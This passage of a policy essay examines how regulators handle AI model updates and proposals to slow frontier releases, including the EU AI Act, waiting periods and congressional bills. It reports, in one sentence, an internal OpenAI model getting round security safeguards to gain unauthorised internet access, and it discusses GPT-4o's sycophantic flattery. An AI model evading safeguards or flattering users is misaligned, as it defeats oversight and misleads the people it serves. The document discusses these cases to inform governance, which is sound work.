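An approval authority first audits the carmaker's system for managing updates and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. Before each update, the carmaker must work out whether the update affects anything covered by the car's original approval, such as braking or steering, and record the answer. If the update does, the authority must extend the approval or issue a new one before the update goes out. The carmaker can release other updates without asking the authority.

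The regulation also uses identification numbers for approved software, and these numbers change when an update affects the approval. An inspector can read the number from the car and check it against the records. If an update fails halfway, the car must return to its earlier version or enter a safe state. The manufacturer must tell owners what an update is for.

Regulators thus assess both the company and its riskier updates, whereas the FDA's abandoned Pre-Cert pilot would not always have assessed both. The scheme has the same weakness as FedRAMP's, because the manufacturer decides which updates are risky. The authority can examine those decisions at the three-yearly audit, but by then cars may have been running a faulty update for a long time.

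American carmakers certify their own vehicles and do not need regulators' approval before sale, but the government can seek a recall if it finds a safety defect. In October 2020 Tesla gave some drivers a test version of its driver-assistance software that could roll through certain stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour. After meetings with regulators, it agreed in January 2022 to recall about 54,000 cars and removed the feature with another update. The repair was quick once Tesla agreed to it, but by then the feature had been in use for 15 months.

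### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The term covers a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A system that keeps learning after sale does not need a new assessment for changes that the provider defined in advance and described in the technical documents. This exemption works much like an American change control plan. Freyer and colleagues report that the Commission has proposed adding such plans to EU medical device law.

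Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. It can retrain the software every quarter on recent applications without a new assessment if the original assessment described this retraining. If it starts using the same software to decide whom to dismiss, it needs a new assessment because the purpose has changed. An unplanned retraining that made the software less accurate for older applicants would probably also require one, but only if somebody measured the effect.

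Many high-risk systems are built on a general-purpose model from another company. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) points out that the model's developer can change how a medical product behaves by retraining the model, even though the hospital using the product has done nothing. The product's seller could reduce this risk by choosing a fixed version of the model and testing any replacement before switching. It would also need a contract that requires the developer to give notice before retiring the old version.

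The Act has no conformity assessment for general-purpose models themselves. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, further training by the same developer generally counts as part of the same model's life, so a new version is not automatically a new model in law. As a rule of thumb, another company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training (10^25 operations for a model trained with 3 × 10^25).

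Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to an update's risk. A company could remove a model's safety training with a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train the model. The reward signals that made GPT-4o sycophantic came late in training, after most of the computing power had been used.

### The Code of Practice and updated models

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice ties duties more closely to a model's behaviour. Under its safety chapter, a company gives the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and gives the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. It therefore lists some of the developments that would require a fresh assessment, unlike an American change control plan, which lists the changes that do not need fresh approval.

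The company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe its explanation has been "materially undermined". This could happen if further training changes what the model can do, the company gives it new tools, or a serious incident occurs. If the company deliberately makes such a change, it must finish a full risk assessment before releasing the new version. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, says this process went far beyond industry practice at the time.

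For its most capable models, a company must also update the report at least every six months, even if nothing has prompted a new assessment. It can skip this update if the model's abilities and behaviour have not changed since the last report, or if it will release a more capable model within a month. Each updated report includes a version number, a date and a record of what changed and why, so the AI Office can follow the company's reasoning.

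The company normally gives the AI Office the first report by the time it releases the model, and any update within five business days of approving that update internally. The report can be up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith and receives an interim report straight away. The interim report must include the company's reasons for accepting the risks but can leave out the detailed test results.

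The Code requires a company to assess its own model and notify the AI Office, but the office does not have to approve the report before release. Under the Act, the office can later require the company to restrict or withdraw the model. But if a version lasts only five days, as the sycophantic GPT-4o did, the test results could arrive after the company has withdrawn it.

It is also doubtful that the Code would have required a full assessment of that update. The Code appeared three months later, but under it a company in the same position would ask whether the change materially undermined its case on systemic risk. Every company must consider the risks of chemical and other weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A model that flatters individual users might count as manipulative, but OpenAI had not noticed the flattery when it released the update. Because the duty depends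 on what the company has reason to believe, it does little to catch faults the company has not looked for.

A company has fewer duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on tests of general and dangerous abilities, though the company can disregard a small gain in ability that does not make the model more dangerous. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the model to cause the harm, and know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. If the model qualifies, the company does not need outside evaluators. If it qualifies for every risk identified, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates.

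This is a sensible way to treat a smaller or cheaper version of a model that testers already understand. It also saves testing time, since the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, which is four of the ten weeks between GPT-4o's major updates. But the reference model may itself have had little scrutiny, because it qualifies if it went on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, the company understands it well, and the company has no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. If the reference model later stops qualifying, the company has six months to find another or meet the full duties.

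The public sees much less of this than the AI Office does. Companies publish summaries of their reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and need not publish them for similarly safe models. CSET criticises this for leaving outsiders with little to examine. An outside researcher would struggle to tell whether a company had used the lighter treatment properly.

### What carries over to general models?

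Fibresolve's plan works because the device answers one question and doctors usually learn the correct answer. Surgical tissue was available for 94.7% of the 300 patients, so researchers could count each version's mistakes. But people ask a chatbot millions of different questions, many with no agreed answer, and one round of training can affect all its replies.

Some parts of a general model do resemble a narrow device. A developer could write a change control plan for the part of a chatbot that detects users in danger. The plan might allow retraining on new examples as long as the updated detector still found at least 70% of real cases and wrongly flagged no more than 0.1% of other conversations. Those figures come from the cautious setting described earlier, which met the assembly's limit on needless alerts. The developer could then update the detector every week without going back to the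 assembly or the regulator.

A plan like this cannot cover an ability that nobody listed. An update meant to improve a model's programming may also make it better at breaking into computers. More testing helps only if it covers the ability that changed. If a fault occurs in one relevant conversation in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 such conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.999^3000). They would learn nothing about hacking from 3,000 conversations about medicine. General models therefore need some open-ended testing as well as fixed tests, as the Code already requires in a full assessment.

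Which updates need fresh approval should also depend less on what the developer expects. A regulator could require a quick set of tests on every new version, including unannounced ones, and a full assessment whenever a result moved by more than an agreed amount. The regulator should compare each version with the last one that had a full assessment, so that many small changes cannot add up unnoticed. These tests would have caught GPT-4o's flattery only if they had measured it, so the regulator should add a test after each serious incident and apply it to all developers.

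Random checks would discourage developers from labelling risky updates as minor. If the regulator fully reviewed one in ten updates labelled minor, a developer that mislabelled ten a year would have a 65% chance of having at least one reviewed (1 − 0.9^10).

Urgent repairs need an exception like FedRAMP's, under which the developer acts first and completes the assessment afterwards. Restoring a fully assessed earlier version should not need approval unless that version has a known security flaw. If it did need approval, OpenAI might have had to leave the sycophantic model in service while it waited for permission to remove it.

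## Could model releases be slowed instead?

Most of the methods described so far adjust public decision-making to the pace developers set. A government could instead make developers slow down. It could delay the release of a finished model, which would give people time to examine it, or slow research, which would give them more time before a more capable model exists.

The idea won support inside the industry in 2026. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing the frontier, according to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Lifland and colleagues use "pacing the frontier" to mean controlling when companies develop models above a given level of ability. They write for the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development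 and wants it to go much more slowly.

### How much time would each measure give?

Under a notice rule, a developer tells a regulator or auditor about a new model and then waits a fixed time. Outside testers have sometimes had very little time; in 2024 the evaluation group METR had 12 days with OpenAI's o1-mini and six with o1-preview, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a minimum of ten days, perhaps rising to 90, before a company could use a new model even internally for anything but safety testing. The waiting period would start when the company filed a "hash", a short fingerprint of the exact model, so an auditor could later check that the company had not swapped in a different version.

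A notice period does not reduce the number of releases. A developer that finishes a version every ten weeks could still release one every ten weeks, each 30 days later. Testers would have time to look for a known fault such as flattery, but a committee that needed 18 months to write a rule would see as many new versions in that time as it does now.

With staged access, a developer releases a model to more people in stages. If a model had to stay at 1% of users for five weeks and at 10% for another ten, a standing panel that needs ten weeks could finish within those 15. But 1% of ChatGPT's users in April 2025 was five million people, so a model can still do harm in the early stages. A stage can also end when a condition is met instead of on a set date. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic has paused the general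 release of new frontier models until its filters for detecting misuse improve. This ties the release to a safeguard, but a panel can't schedule its meetings without knowing when the stage will end.

If regulators had to approve models before release, each release would wait until the review was finished. As a rough guide, the FDA's median review times for AI medical devices are about five months to a year, which would leave time for a citizens' jury. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that approval would probably not work for the most capable models, because nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Regulators would have to make judgements without a principled basis, under heavy pressure to say yes, and developers might then carry on as before with official approval. The objection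 is persuasive for catastrophic risks. It is weaker for narrower questions that testers can measure, such as whether a chatbot refers people in danger to help.

Other proposals would limit how fast capabilities grow. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of computing power that a company uses to make its models more capable, and having auditors verify compliance. In the paper's example, that share falls from 64% to 19%, while the share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

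Lifland and colleagues list further options, including a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research. They would eventually prefer a limit on the risk itself, such as less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. Just under 1% a month would add up to about 11% over a year (1 − 0.99^12). Auditors could estimate whether a company was under the limit, but an assembly would have a better claim than auditors to set it.

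OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think this would help but warn that companies could game the number. Pachocki concedes that perplexity misses advances made outside pretraining, the first stage of training.

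The longest delays would need several companies or countries to slow down or pause together. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project proposed in July to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040.

| Measure | Time it could give | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days' notice | 30 days | Independent testers |
| Staged access, as in the example above | 15 weeks | Testers and a standing panel |
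| Approval before release | About five months to a year, at the FDA's pace | A regulator and a citizens' jury |
| 15% cap on computing power for capability research | About a year | A citizens' assembly that has already prepared |
| Coordinated slowdown to 2040 | About 13 years | Standards bodies and rulemaking agencies |

Unlike notice, limits on growth could also make decisions last longer. If a cap halved the rate of relevant releases, an 18-month process would span about six of them instead of 11, and a fragile premise's chance of surviving would rise from 57% to 74%.

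### What Anthropic and OpenAI did

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models the same month, after an internal model got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access.

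On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Constantin reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if the company is not satisfied by January. Anthropic wants the time to protect the model's files from theft and to improve the model's alignment, or how reliably it behaves as intended. The company is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

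Amodei added that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. He called this an experiment. Later that day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting how far AI should surpass human intelligence and adjusting those limits over time.

Anthropic gave something up by taking these steps, and it took them before any law required it to. But Anthropic chose the length of each delay and can end it whenever it likes, so no public body could rely on having that time.

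### How could a six-week delay buy only three days?

Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, but thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's computer model of how AI research speeds up as AI does more of the work. The forecasters compare when AI reaches a milestone with and without a policy. Because many inputs are uncertain, the results vary widely, so the forecasters report the median.

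The estimate is so small because research continues during the delay. Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods with the models they already have, and training can use those improvements when it starts in January. The company mainly loses the help that the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks. If that help would have made research 6% faster (an invented figure), the company would fall behind by about 2.5 days over the 42-day delay.

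In these simulations, the 14-day wait has a larger effect if the company applies it to every new model, because the help lost during each wait adds up. Gould and Bostock (2026) independently ran the same simulation model for a later milestone, superintelligence, in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
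| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 15% cap on computing power for capability research | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

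The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks a 14-day wait is hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once AI starts to improve itself. Six waits add up to 84 days, but the simulated delay is less than half that because researchers keep working during each wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

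All these figures depend on contestable assumptions. The AI Futures model assumes that AI quickly gets better at judging which experiments are worth running. In a variant by ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, AI is slower to learn which results will hold up in real use. That one change moved the forecast for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029. The two-to-three-day estimate may be steadier than the forecast dates because it is the difference between two runs of the same model, but it is not a measurement.

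Delaying a release also helps mainly with questions about that release, while a citizens' panel would ask broader ones. If the next Claude reaches the public six weeks late, a panel examining it gains nearly six weeks, but people trying to agree on rules before AI can automate its own research gain almost no time.

### What has Congress proposed?

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for a federal law covering the whole industry. Companies would assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government or licensed testers would examine the models, and outside evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and the responsible agency could lengthen the wait. The government could also block a release, or internal training and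 use, through a defined procedure.

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December 2026, but none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What sets it apart | Time it would give |
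|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Uncertain, since it depends on when the regulator blocks a model |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before a developer releases an advanced model | As long as approval takes |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions against third parties, and power to require limits on capability growth | Potentially the most, but most measures would take 18 months to start |

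The MONITOR Act would change the default most clearly, because a model would stay off the market until the regulator approved it. The SAFE AI Act goes further on research, which approval before release does not slow. But if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act on 1 January 2027, most of its measures would start in July 2028. That is a year after the AI Futures Project's median forecast for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work, and seven months before the date in ronbodkin's slower version.

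A new regulator needs time to hire staff and write tests, but Congress could start the simplest measures immediately. For example, a developer can give notice of a release before anyone has designed a test for it. Lifland and colleagues argue that the government could already require companies to slow down with very little preparation, though more preparation would make the slowdown cheaper and more effective.

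How a federal law treats state laws matters more when the federal measures start late. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that a Senate draft from September would have let the federal government block unsafe models but also overridden state AI laws. If an override took effect immediately and the federal measures 18 months later, the public would have less protection in between than it has now. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, approvingly quotes Amodei, who wants a federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas. By September members of Congress had become more willing to regulate AI, but McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, cautioned that they might not do it quickly.

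### Competition between companies and with China

A company that slows down alone may lose customers to a rival, and the public gets the rival's model instead. Amodei describes six weeks as "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He hopes good practices will spread anyway, since companies compete for staff who care about safety. Mowshowitz replies that a company leading a race to be safe is also leading a race to superintelligence, and so speeds up both. A law that binds every American developer would address the objection better than one company setting a good example.

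A slowdown in the United States would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months, so a year's delay could erase it. Lifland and colleagues respond that a US slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies learn partly from American ones, by training on their models' outputs or stealing their methods. This is plausible, but the size of the effect is hard to estimate.

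Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. He would use export controls to preserve the American lead while talking to China about safety. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

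How much this disagreement matters depends on the procedure. A lead of six to 12 months is long enough for testers, a standing panel or a citizens' jury. It is too short for a European standard, which takes 6.1 years, so a country that wanted to hold models back that long would need an international agreement first.

Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, further limit how long closed models can usefully be delayed. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculates that on 3 December the best open-weight model, which was Chinese, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed model. An earlier analysis, *how far behind are open models*, put the gap at eight to ten months on tests with private questions and four to six on public ones, so a developer's scores on familiar tests may overstate its model's ability. Thirty days' notice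 for closed models is shorter than any of these gaps, but a year's delay would give open models time to catch up, unless they also slowed down because they had less to copy.

### Delayed benefits, held-up repairs and internal use

Slowing releases can also harm people. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and a slower AI industry might leave other families in the same position. Such losses count against a delay under the waiting test described earlier.

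Some of the safety gained by slowing releases may be available without the delay. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts it to 51%. If the chance is 25%, it falls to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of those under the best rule Gan tested that also took computing power from capability research. The percentages follow from assumptions that nobody can check. Still, if the purpose of slowing down is to free computing power for safety research, taking it from customers may work nearly as well. Moving computing power this way gives an assembly no extra time, however, because new capabilities arrive on the same dates.

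A waiting period could also delay a repair. The proposal by annawang would let the auditor release one named version early, but only to respond to a specific incident. A standards or legislative body would then confirm or revoke the permission. Limiting the exception to one version and one incident should stop a developer from labelling an ordinary upgrade as a repair.

The most serious weakness of release rules is that a company can keep using a model it has not released. While a panel spends ten weeks on that model, the company can use it to build the next one, so the panel may end up ruling on a model the company already regards as old. This is why Amodei and annawang want waiting periods to cover internal use. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) slightly favour caps on computing power over such waits. They would ideally combine the two, because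 a cap slows research immediately while a wait does more in the long run. Either rule needs inspectors inside the company, since outsiders cannot see which model an engineer is using.

### Who would use the time?

Anthropic plans to spend its six weeks on security and alignment, work that doesn't require an assembly. A government would struggle to fit public deliberation into the same six weeks, because preparation alone nearly always takes at least five weeks.

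Amodei's proposed wait is closer to what a public body could use. A standing panel needs ten weeks, which fits within 90 days but not 60. A full assembly needs 59 weeks, with 12 for preparation and 47 for meetings, which is longer than the year that Larsen and Dean's cap might provide. It could finish in time if organisers prepared before the cap began. Larsen and Dean think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up a more durable system.

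Delaying a model release while no public body is deliberating can still be worthwhile if testers or security engineers need the time. That delay is much harder to justify when the open question is about values, such as whether a chatbot may alert a user's relatives.

A government should therefore set up the panel before it imposes long waits, which would also be cheaper. When a new model raised a question of values, the regulator could refer the question to the panel and hold the release until a set deadline. If the developer could still withdraw the model later, it could release it after the deadline even if the panel had not reported, so opponents would gain nothing by stalling the panel. For a model with downloadable files, the wait should continue until the panel reports.
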